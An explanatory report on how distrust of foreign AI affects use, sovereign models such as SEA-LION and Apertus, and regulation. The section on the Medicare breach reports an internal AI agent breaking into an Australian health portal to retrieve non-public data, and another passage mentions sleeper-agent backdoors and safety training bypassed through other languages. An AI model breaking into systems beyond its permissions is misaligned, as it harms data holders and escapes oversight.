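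In the choice model, a block that people can evade reduces a foreign AI's appeal by the trouble of getting around it. If that trouble counts as 1 unit, a foreign AI with a quality lead of 1.5 and a distrust penalty of 0.5 falls from 73% of users to 50%. The Italians who evaded the block clearly wanted ChatGPT more than they feared the harms that worried the regulator. They were probably unusually keen users, and nobody knows how many others were glad of the regulator's protection or just waited.

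Restrictions on DeepSeek are harder to evaluate because many began within weeks of its sudden popularity, when use might have fallen anyway as the novelty wore off. South Korea suspended new downloads but allowed them again in April 2025. If the suspension had been the main obstacle, use should have recovered, but Microsoft still found minimal uptake in the second half of the year. The suspension may have done lasting damage to DeepSeek's reputation. However, Microsoft also found minimal uptake in Israel, and it attributes the low use in both countries to people already having alternatives that met their needs.

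The low use of DeepSeek in North America and Europe is also consistent with both explanations. Governments there warned about DeepSeek, and people already had ChatGPT, which was familiar and had a free version. Even a user with no opinion of China would have had little reason to switch.

### Boycotts of American products

Boycotts reflect a change in people's feelings about a country, not in its products. Many Canadians stopped buying American goods in early 2025, after President Trump imposed tariffs and spoke of making Canada the 51st state. Danes organised boycotts over his demands for Greenland, a Danish territory. If hostility to the United States had a large effect on AI use, its growth should have slowed in both countries, because most of the AI on offer was American.

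Microsoft's estimates allow a rough comparison with countries that started from similar levels.

| Country | First half of 2025 (%) | First quarter of 2026 (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26.6 | 31.2 | 4.6 |
| Germany | 26.5 | 31.1 | 4.6 |
| Poland | 26.4 | 31.0 | 4.6 |
| Canada | 33.5 | 37.3 | 3.8 |
| Belgium | 33.5 | 39.0 | 5.5 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 39.5 | 5.0 |

Denmark's growth was the same as Germany's and Poland's, so there is no sign of a boycott there. Canada started at the same level as Belgium but grew by 1.7 points less. If boycotts explained that whole difference, boycotters would be about 4% of the users Canada would otherwise have had. But a gap this small could easily have other causes, and Norway also grew slowly, by 3.3 points from a higher starting level.

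These figures would miss several kinds of boycott. Microsoft counts use of any generative AI, so it would still count a Dane who switched from ChatGPT to the French company Mistral's chatbot, or a Canadian who cancelled a ChatGPT subscription but kept using the free version. The boycotts also began during the first half of 2025, so the starting figures may already include some of their effect.

The OECD's measure avoids the first problem because it counts only visitors to the three American sites. On average across the countries it covers, these visitors rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Boycotts may have slowed growth in particular countries, but they did not prevent this overall rise.

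Canadians did change their behaviour where it was easier. Statistics Canada counted 35% fewer return trips by car from the United States in April 2025 than a year earlier. Someone who gives up a weekend in Vermont can go to Quebec instead, and their friends will hear about it. In Denmark, the country's largest supermarket owner, Salling Group, helped shoppers by marking European brands on its price labels. Giving up ChatGPT is harder because a person has to find a replacement that is nearly as good, and other people are unlikely to notice the change.

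The choice model predicts this when American chatbots are much better than their rivals, so the lack of a visible boycott is weak evidence of goodwill. With the same level of hostility, American developers could lose many more users if a Canadian or European chatbot became almost as good.

### Firms and public buyers

Organisations can ban AI products they distrust. Microsoft banned its employees from using DeepSeek in 2025, according to ClickOrlando, although it also sold customers access to DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model on its Azure cloud. The two decisions are compatible because customers who use R1 on Azure send their data to Microsoft, not to DeepSeek. A company with lawyers and a security team can reject one way of accessing a model and accept another, but individuals rarely get to make that distinction.

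In the choice model, a ban removes the foreign product from the list of options, so its quality no longer matters. Suppose a firm has 5,000 employees. If they each chose their own assistant, 73%, or 3,650, would use the foreign one. If the security department excludes it, only people who break the rules would use it. If the firm signs a contract for it, almost all 5,000 may use it, including many who would have chosen a domestic product. Adoption therefore depends far more on whether a few officials distrust the product than on whether most employees do.

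Public buyers are more likely than consumers to make country of origin a formal criterion. The governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices did so mostly because of China's legal power over the company, and they did not have to show that its answers were bad. Officials may lose their jobs if they approve a foreign service that later leaks data, but they probably won't be criticized for rejecting a good one. This encourages them to be cautious even when they think the risk is small.

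A government ban can also affect companies it doesn't cover. A contractor that works for both the Australian government and private clients may drop DeepSeek altogether, because running two systems costs more than running one.

Some market data fits the idea that large organisations are more cautious about where a model comes from. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, where developers can switch between models easily, while three American companies dominate among American enterprises. But large firms also pay for technical support and for products that work with their existing software, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to distrust.

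### Whether use builds trust

Using AI could also affect how much people trust it. People may try a foreign chatbot because it is free, find its answers helpful and begin to trust it. Gallup found a strong connection between frequent use and trust but can't tell which causes the other, according to Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist there (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

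Denmark's trust index did not rise as private use almost doubled, which counts against the idea that use reliably builds trust. Lucau and colleagues also cite a Danish study that found no connection between experience with generative AI and trust in it. People who recognised the tools' limits trusted them less, which suggests that experience can lower trust as easily as raise it.

Alkhamees and colleagues found that 98% of computing students at four universities in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had tried AI, but that their trust in it was only moderate. When nearly everyone has tried a technology, distrust can no longer show in whether people use it, but it may still show in what they use it for. For example, students might ask a chatbot to explain an error but not to write their coursework.

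Average trust among users can fall even when nobody loses trust. Suppose 20 early users rate their trust at 6 out of 7. If another 20 people join later and their trust rises from 3 to 4, the average among users drops from 6 to 5. Surveys that follow the same people over time would avoid this problem.

Gallup's question was about whether AI gives accurate information, so it mainly measures competence trust. Experience should affect competence trust much more than goodwill trust, since people find out when a recipe fails or a program crashes.

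If use does build trust, free services and preinstalled apps could have effects that outlast the promotion. In the choice model, the share of users choosing a foreign chatbot with a quality lead of 1.5 would rise from 73% to 82% if experience gradually removed all distrust. However, habit would produce much the same data, because people also stay with a chatbot that stores their preferences and old conversations. Researchers could tell the two apart by offering some users an easy way to move their preferences and conversations to an equally good domestic rival, since those who had stayed only out of habit would have little reason to refuse.

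## National and locally aligned models

A government that distrusts foreign AI can pay for an alternative. "Sovereign AI" refers to the policy of keeping AI models, data or computing under national control, but it has also become a label for several different products. Some involve no local model, while others involve a locally aligned model, which developers have trained or adapted to fit the language, norms or laws of a particular country or region.

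### Four products with one name

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a definition that divides sovereign AI into control of the training data, the model, the computers, and the questions and answers that pass through them. A country can have one kind without the others. For example, if Kenya hosts an American company's model in a data centre near Nairobi, it has the computers on its soil but no influence over what the model learned.

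| Product | Worries it can answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Computers located in the country | Secrecy, if a local organisation runs them; industrial policy | Language and values, which depend on the model |
| A model trained from scratch in the country | Secrecy, cut-off and industrial policy; language and values, if the developers have enough data and skill | Quality, and the supply of foreign chips |
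| A foreign open-weight model adapted in the country | Language; secrecy and cut-off, if a local organisation runs it | Values and hidden flaws from the original model; access to later versions |
| A foreign service adjusted for the local market | Language, and some differences in values | Secrecy and cut-off |

Industrial policy here means wanting local skills, companies and jobs. This motive doesn't depend on distrust of foreign developers, because a government might trust OpenAI completely and still want its own engineers to know how to train a model.

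A foreign service adjusted for local users is the easiest of these products to oversell. An American chatbot may use perfect Thai and follow Thai etiquette, but its owner can still read the conversations and switch it off. Even a model that runs entirely on local machines leaves some dependence on foreign suppliers. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting open-weight models, calls sovereignty "a spectrum rather than a threshold" and acknowledges that adaptation does not reduce the need for foreign AI chips.

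### How developers adapt a foreign model

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, trained its first SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models from scratch in 2023 but has since switched to adapting foreign models. Its technical report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how it adapted two of the American chipmaker Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 models for Southeast Asia.

The first step is continued pre-training. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The local developers resume that training with text they have chosen. The larger SEA-LION model, with 120 billion parameters, was trained on another 33.5 billion tokens, and the smaller one on another 150 billion. The text included Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese material and translations paired with English. The developers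 also included code, mathematics and reasoning problems, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose old skills. This step mainly changes the model's knowledge and its ability in each language.

The next stage uses instruction data, which are requests paired with good answers, to teach the model to do what a user asks instead of just continuing the text. AI Singapore combined this data with distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger "teacher" model shows which token it would have chosen at each point. The teacher was a larger Nvidia model, so the Singaporean model was learning from an American one for the second time.

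Preference data show the model which of several acceptable answers people like better. They affect its tone, its judgement and what it refuses to do, so they are the most direct way to teach it local values. Ideally, native speakers would supply the data. Thian reports in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that AI Singapore works with linguists and native speakers who contribute text and check whether the model's outputs represent their cultures accurately.

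Swiss researchers trained a model called Apertus from scratch. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven principles and surveyed people about it (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). On average, 97% of respondents with an opinion approved of each principle. But the principles include preventing harm and communicating respectfully, which few people anywhere would oppose, so this approval is weak evidence that the charter is distinctively Swiss. The researchers then relied on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to interpret the charter. It scored answers to controversial questions by how well they followed the principles, and the researchers trained Apertus on the results.

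Feedback from users could reduce this reliance on a foreign judge. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton will give the Apertus team feedback that users of its AI assistant, Lumo, volunteer. But Proton has customers well beyond Switzerland, so some of this feedback may come from users abroad.

Developers can use local tests to find out what to fix in a model. AI Singapore's test suite, SEA-HELM, covers seven languages and uses tasks that native speakers helped to write or translate. In one Filipino task, the model is given a situation that people in the Philippines might face and has to write a suitable response, with no options to choose from. A translated American exam would not test this kind of local knowledge.

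### What an adapted model inherits

An adapted model usually keeps its base model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's because replacing it would have required changing the parameters connected to it. The report found that Nvidia's tokenizer produced about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did for Khmer, Lao and Tamil.

Suppose a Tamil document takes 2,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 10,000 with Nvidia's. A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once could fit 64 of these documents before but only 12 now, and each now takes far more computing to process. The programme gave up a useful local tokenizer it had already built when it changed its base model.

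The finished model may also contain some of the base developer's work unchanged. After doing its own training, AI Singapore merged each model with one of Nvidia's by combining their parameters. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on Southeast Asian models, describes merging as a way to limit forgetting. Merging may also preserve things the local developers would rather remove.

Political positions can carry over too. Developers can correct them only if they know to look for them, as some did with a DeepSeek model's answers about Uyghurs. A test of Burmese grammar won't reveal how a model answers questions about Taiwan, or whether it has hidden behaviour like that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

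Local models built on global ones probably also inherit their weak safety training. Thian reports that developers of global models do this training mostly in English, so a user can sometimes get a harmful answer by asking in a Southeast Asian language. AI Singapore has built a separate filter, SEA-Guard, partly for this reason.

### Base models and costs

SEA-LION has changed its base models repeatedly. Version 3 used models from Meta and Google, according to *SEA-LION* (2025). In November 2025, TechNode (2025) reported that the programme had dropped Meta's models for Alibaba's Qwen. The programme did not switch entirely from American to Chinese models, since version 4 also came in a form based on Google's Gemma. Another variant used Apertus. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* again used Qwen, and version 4.8 used Nvidia's models. The programme seems to choose whichever base is useful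 at the time, which makes it easier for a small state to avoid siding with either the United States or China.

Adapting a model takes far less computing than training one. Adapting the larger SEA-LION v4.8 model took about 8,700 GPU-hours, calculated from the numbers of processors and hours in its report (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The main training run for the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU-hours, nearly 700 times as many. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the SEA-LION adaptation would cost about $26,000 and the Apertus run about $18 million.

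These figures leave out staff, data, failed experiments and, for SEA-LION, Nvidia's spending on the base model. The programmes' budgets are larger. The Singaporean programme that funds SEA-LION and a second family of models has a budget of S$70 million, according to Tan (2025) in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. Apertus and related Swiss models received more than 10 million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer and money from the board that oversees the federal technical universities, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. SATW's *Compliant by design* puts the cost of electricity for training Apertus at over a million Swiss francs.

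Larger countries are also paying for their own models. 김 (2026) reports in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전* that governments in South Korea, Japan, India, Europe and the Middle East are funding domestic AI development, and that the startup Socket AI is part of a government-led effort in India.

France's Mistral is a commercial company rather than a national programme. In *[유미's 픽] 미·중 AI 패권 틈새 노린 코히어·미스트랄AI…소버린 AI 경쟁 본격화*, 장 (2026) describes Mistral and Canada's Cohere as a third source of models for governments and firms that want to depend less on America and China. Both companies advertise control over data, secure installation and support for local languages. For a buyer in Seoul, though, Mistral is still a foreign developer with its own home government. SATW also lists Mistral with OpenAI and DeepSeek among developers whose training data users can't check.

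### Results on local tests

Adaptation clearly improved the larger SEA-LION model. The table compares its SEA-HELM scores with those of the Nvidia model it was adapted from. Higher scores are better.

| Language | Nvidia's model | SEA-LION v4.8 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 | 34.52 |
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 | 26.37 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 | 15.05 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 | 12.05 |
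| Malay | 68.66 | 73.25 | 4.59 |
| Filipino | 66.92 | 71.01 | 4.09 |
| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 | 2.32 |
| Average | 49.30 | 63.44 | 14.14 |

Tamil and Burmese account for about three-fifths of the total gain. Indonesian has far more speakers than either, but adaptation added little because Nvidia's model already performed well in it. The benefit of a regional model may therefore be greatest for people whose languages global developers neglect, and small for most of the region's population.

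More local text doesn't guarantee better cultural knowledge. The larger model's scores on cultural tasks rose in all seven languages, but the smaller model scored lower than Nvidia's corresponding model in Thai (48.98 versus 50.71) and Tamil (3.27 versus 10.16), and both scored zero in Burmese.

AI Singapore also created the test, and its report compares SEA-LION only with Nvidia's models. A Burmese business choosing between SEA-LION and Google's Gemini would need to know whether SEA-LION's 31.35 is better than Gemini's score, which a comparison with a weak base model doesn't show.

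Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, wrote a test of knowledge about Switzerland in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. Before instruction training, the larger Apertus model scored 60.2%, compared with 72.7% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 72.0% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The smaller version scored 62.1%, ahead of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (58.5%) and just behind Alibaba's smallest model in the comparison (63.9%).

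A foreign model can evidently score higher on knowledge of a country than that country's own model. One possible reason is that the Swiss researchers excluded documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says that full openness rules out some data and that this affects performance. These scores describe only the first version of Apertus. The team released Apertus 1.5, which has better reasoning and can process images, in July 2026.

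*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) compared specialised and general models on seven Arabic tests, including school exams from North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. A closed model from the company Arabic.AI had the highest average score and led on six tests. This is some evidence that a specialised model can outperform general ones, but Arabic.AI helped to produce the leaderboard, and the researchers excluded models whose "thinking" mode they couldn't turn off, which may have removed strong competitors.

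The open models specialised for Arabic did worse than the general ones. Mai and colleagues point out that the newest of these specialised families was more than a year old, so age may explain the gap. Even if it does, a government that wants its own model would have to pay to keep it up to date.

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is similarly weak outside its main purpose. In the Apertus team's tests, ALLaM's 7-billion-parameter version scored 50.6% on a multilingual knowledge exam, compared with 57.1% for Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 64.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The exam covers many languages besides Arabic, so it is a poor measure of how well ALLaM would serve a Saudi ministry.

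Local teams can achieve less through adaptation when the available open base models are weak. On a leaderboard for African languages from UBC NLP, a Canadian university research group, a preview of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.67, while the best open-weight model, from Cohere, scored 29.93. A local team can't adapt Gemini, and would have to raise the Cohere model's score by about 26 points to match it.

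Knowledge tests may also overstate the abilities of adapted models. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a paper on Thai models, observes that adapted models often know their region well but lag behind leading models in following instructions, using tools and carrying out multi-step tasks as agents. For example, a model might pass Thailand's national school exams but be unable to reliably book an appointment for a clinic.

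### Who wants local models

Governments provide much of the money for national models, so a model's existence is poor evidence of user demand. Even governments often support sovereign AI in principle without budgeting much for it. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts over 60 countries with national AI strategies, but only a handful that backed them with dedicated spending on computing.

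Foreign suppliers encourage demand for national models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Nvidia promotes the idea that every country needs sovereign AI and uses the label for its own adapted multilingual models. Nvidia also sells the chips that countries use to train and run national models. Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version of SEA-LION. OpenAI had a political reason for releasing two open-weight models in August 2025, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) quotes its statement that such models help "expand democratic AI rails". A country that adopts a national model to become independent of one foreign company can therefore end up as a customer of another.

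Some local organizations do choose these models for practical reasons. The Indonesian technology group GoTo began using SEA-LION in early 2024. Its chief data officer told The Straits Times that training a model from scratch is often too expensive (Malay Mail, 2025). In Switzerland, the AI company Artificialy told Swissinfo that it often prefers Apertus for translation, particularly for sensitive documents or the four national languages. The canton of Ticino decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages.

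Other companies have tried a local model and decided not to adopt it yet. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 much improved but still worse than commercial models at keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources, and had not used Apertus for any client. South Korea's government funds domestic models, but the figures on model releases showed that the country's developers build on Chinese base models more than three times as often as on Korean ones.

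Download figures are a poor measure of use. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 deployments outside the team. SEA-LION had about 235,000 downloads by May 2025, according to Malay Mail. Thirteen months later, The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) put the total at more than 200,000. The later figure may be out of date, but it is not evidence of growth. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* lists some adopters that were still at an early stage, including UN Women, whose complaint service for workers in Thailand was a proof of concept.

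In polls, people say they trust models from their own country most, but few have had a good domestic model to choose. A government could test whether this stated trust affects use by offering its staff a domestic and a foreign assistant side by side, at the same price and with the same surrounding software, and recording which one they keep using.

### Bargaining power and resilience

A domestic model can be worth having even if people seldom use it. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) presents sovereign AI as having more than one possible supplier. A seller can't charge as much when the buyer has an alternative.

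Suppose each acceptable answer is worth $1 to the health ministry, and running a model in its own data centre costs $10,000 a year. The American service would give the ministry 92,000 acceptable answers a year, so without an alternative the ministry would pay up to $92,000 for it. The university's model would give it 74,000, worth $64,000 after costs, so with that model available the ministry should pay no more than $28,000 for the American service. The Chinese open-weight model would give it 87,000, worth $77,000 after costs, which lowers the limit to $15,000.

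In this example, the free Chinese model gives the ministry more bargaining power against the American company than the national model does. The national model helps the ministry bargain only if the ministry has ruled out Chinese AI or the American company thinks it has. Governments that ban Chinese models for security reasons therefore have more to gain from a domestic one, and should count the lost bargaining power as a disadvantage of the ban.

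National control also protects a country against being cut off from AI, but mostly for models it already has. SATW notes that Switzerland was lucky to buy the Nvidia chips for its supercomputer before the United States restricted their export. A country that relies on imported chips could keep running its current model through a dispute, but might struggle to train a better one.

*Thomson* offers a reply to the charge that an adapted model never escapes its foreign base. Developers can build each new generation from their own previous model, so dependence on the foreign base fades with time. This is possible, but SEA-LION's developers have instead moved to new foreign bases as they appeared. Starting from their own older model would have made them more independent, but their product would probably have been worse.

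### Lag and state control

The main practical objection to national models is that a small country will spend a great deal on a model that is already out of date. An engineer at Artificialy, which views Apertus favourably, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. The gap in local languages is also narrowing, since general models have become much better at Korean and Japanese without any national programme.

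The project's leaders say they aren't trying to win that race. One of them, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is to provide transparent AI that organisations can build on. SATW adds that Apertus lets students work on a modern model, which they could rarely do otherwise. These are good reasons for a research programme but weaker reasons to make civil servants use Apertus, unless it suits their task as well as it suits translation.

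*Sovereign AI* (2025), a paper written with India in mind, describes the choice as a balance between national control and the benefits of openness to foreign models, clouds and research. On that view, a country with limited money could adapt an open model for the languages that foreign developers neglect and buy general services from abroad. It would get much of the local fit of a model built from scratch at a small part of the cost, but it would train fewer people to build one.

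The political objection is that a national model gives the state more control over what people read. The government may fund the developer, choose the training text and decide what counts as an unsafe answer. The methods used to adapt a safety filter to local norms could also make it suppress criticism. A member of the SEA-LION team told Thian that some Southeast Asian values may differ from those in global models, and SEA-HELM tests whether models can recognise culturally inappropriate prompts. A filter adapted to local norms can protect people from insults that an American developer would miss, but where insulting the ruler is a crime, officials could also ask developers to block political jokes.

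Openness offers some protection, because outsiders can examine the training data and run their own copy of the model. The Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus, a publicly funded model, on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. The politicians can't read Bajour's searches or change the answers. If the canton offered Apertus only as a hosted chatbot, the journalists would have to trust the canton not to do either.

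## How distrust shapes regulation and international rules

Few countries can replace foreign developers, so governments also try to control them by law. A health ministry, for example, could exclude Chinese models from its tender, or it could require every supplier to keep records in the country, allow independent tests and report failures within a day. The exclusion is an origin-based rule, which restricts a company because of its home country or its owners. The conditions are origin-neutral because they apply to every supplier, though they may mainly affect foreign ones if those dominate the market.

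### Rules that name a country

Like the bans on DeepSeek, some American rules about software are based on the company's country of origin. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars the sale of cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with 2027 models. The 2024 law on TikTok covers apps from companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or at least 20% owned by people there. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could not have complied by improving its privacy policy. In January 2026 it moved the American business into a joint venture in which it kept 19.9%.

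Enforcing origin-based rules takes fairly little work, because officials have to establish who owns a company but don't have to examine its software. But the rules are crude, since they exclude a careful Chinese developer while admitting a careless American one. They are also hard to apply to a product with several origins. A government that banned Chinese AI would have to decide whether the ban covered a South Korean app built on Alibaba's Qwen.

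A neutrally worded rule can also exclude foreign developers. China's requirement that AI services uphold "core socialist values" doesn't mention nationality, but an American company could hardly meet it without changing what its chatbot tells people about Taiwan.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, summarise their training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

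Most models above that threshold are American or Chinese, but this isn't evidence of distrust. If 19 of the 20 companies that make such models are foreign, any rule about them will mostly affect foreign companies. A threshold set just above the largest European model would be more suspicious. The EU doesn't seem to have done this, since the research group Epoch AI estimated that a 2024 model from France's Mistral exceeded the threshold.

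The Act's preamble says the rules should apply regardless of where a company is established, to protect people's rights and give companies a level playing field. It also explains that the law applies abroad because a European company could otherwise avoid it by paying a foreign contractor to run an AI system and send back the results. One requirement applies only to foreign companies, which generally have to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there. This gives regulators someone in the EU to deal with, which would be useful even if they trusted the company.

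American politicians have objected to the EU's digital rules. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies and spared Chinese ones. The EU's AI Act, however, does cover Chinese developers. Among American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta refused.

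The Act does a poor job of protecting European industry, if that is its purpose. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to delay it for two years, and companies rarely ask to delay rules that protect them. Compliance can also be harder for smaller firms. A cost of €5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with €50 billion in revenue, but 1% for one with €500 million.

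California is a useful comparison because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. In September 2025 it passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Californian lawmakers were mostly regulating local companies, so governments can adopt rules like these without distrusting foreigners. Distrust may still have made Europeans stricter, but we can't tell from the text of the EU's Act.

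### The Medicare breach

In Australia, a foreign developer's AI caused a security breach before the country's planned AI laws were in place. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

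The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had not reached patients' histories, individual claims or bank details (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). But the news took three months to reach the centre of government.

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaches the portal | 19 June | – |
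| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. It also sent its email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) that the company wanted to learn more of the facts first. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI had found the breach by reviewing billions of its own training and evaluation runs, which no outsider could have done.

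Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents rapidly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to every developer of frontier (most advanced) AI models that wants to operate in Australia.

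It is still unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, pointed out that Australia would prosecute a person who did the same. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in, and criminal liability usually depends on what a person intended or knew. A government review therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Existing law may cover more than developers assume. In *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, White quotes the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, as saying that AI companies calling for regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already."

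The breach strengthened plans that Australia already had. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) says the government was preparing AI laws for 2027 and had been talking more forcefully about regulation before the news broke. Pearlman cites a Lowy Institute poll from June, before OpenAI disclosed the breach, in which 64% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

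### What foreignness added

OpenAI's nationality contributed little to the breach itself. An agent from a Melbourne company could have exploited the same flaw in the portal, and Services Australia would have been just as unaware of it. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so there is no sign that it was careless with Australia in particular.

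The companies' location abroad mattered more when Australians tried to hold someone responsible. White reports that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October because of short notice, and that the Senate later cancelled the hearing. Both companies testified to another committee five days later, with Kwon travelling from the United States. A local company could also have asked for more time, but a parliament can more easily compel a witness in Sydney than one in San Francisco.

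A penalty for an American company can also become a dispute with Washington. *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House objected to a draft rule requiring social media platforms to prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds, and classed the fines with digital services taxes. The warning came two weeks before Albanese disclosed the breach, so Australia already knew that regulating technology companies could cause trouble with an ally. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told The Straits Times that the government seemed to have decided that public concern favoured acting anyway.

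But foreign AI companies also need Australian approval for some projects. OpenAI has a partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney that needs state approval. Anthropic has a partner for a 2.16-gigawatt data centre in Queensland that also needs approval from the Foreign Investment Review Board. That requirement gives Australia a power over Anthropic's project that it would not have over a purely Australian one.

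The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, proposes exchanging staff with frontier developers. It also recommends encouraging them to do research and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". A company with laboratories and staff in Australia has more to lose by ignoring Australian law. But officials may hesitate to punish a company whose jobs and investment they have worked to attract.

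Australia banned DeepSeek from federal systems in 2025 without citing any misuse of Australians' data, but it responded to an actual OpenAI breach by pressing ahead with rules for all frontier developers. This difference is reasonable if Australia fears the Chinese state's intentions but mainly doubts OpenAI's control of its agents and its readiness to admit failures. Testing and reporting rules can address poor control and slow reporting, but not a hostile government. However, Australia is also an American ally and depends heavily on American technology, so banning OpenAI would have harmed it far more. Both reasons probably contributed to the difference.

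Australia also makes demands that are not about safety. It refuses to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models on Australian content without licences from the owners, which benefits Australian publishers and artists. Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the committee it would be "technically impossible" to reach agreements for all the content used in training. The licensing rule looks more like protection of a local industry than the incident-reporting rules do, but it would also apply to Australian developers, and paying people for their work is a reasonable aim.

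### Whom Americans and Chinese trust to govern AI

Distrust also affects whether countries can agree on international AI rules. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China that asked people whom they trusted to govern AI globally. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between.

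These are rankings, so even a top rank doesn't mean that trust is high, and Pew's polling suggests that it isn't high in the United States. The result also shouldn't be extended to countries outside the rivalry, such as Nigeria, where people trusted both powers more than their own country.

The rankings suggest why a neutral organisation could be useful. Suppose that in both the US and China, 70% of people trust their own government, 45% trust the EU and 20% trust the other country's government. Then 70% of Americans but only 20% of Chinese people would trust an American-led body, and a Chinese-led body would have the opposite problem. A European-led body would have the trust of 45% of people in each country.

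Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and supported international cooperation tended to trust every party more, including the rival. Li suggests that emphasising shared benefits might narrow the gap in trust. That is possible, but a correlation in a survey can't show that such messages would work. People may support cooperation because they are already trusting.

### American and Chinese offers

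The two governments want other countries to adopt their AI and their ideas about governing it. In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an American AI export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government can support them with loans and diplomacy. A country that buys a package gets a working system quickly, but depends on American suppliers for every part of it.

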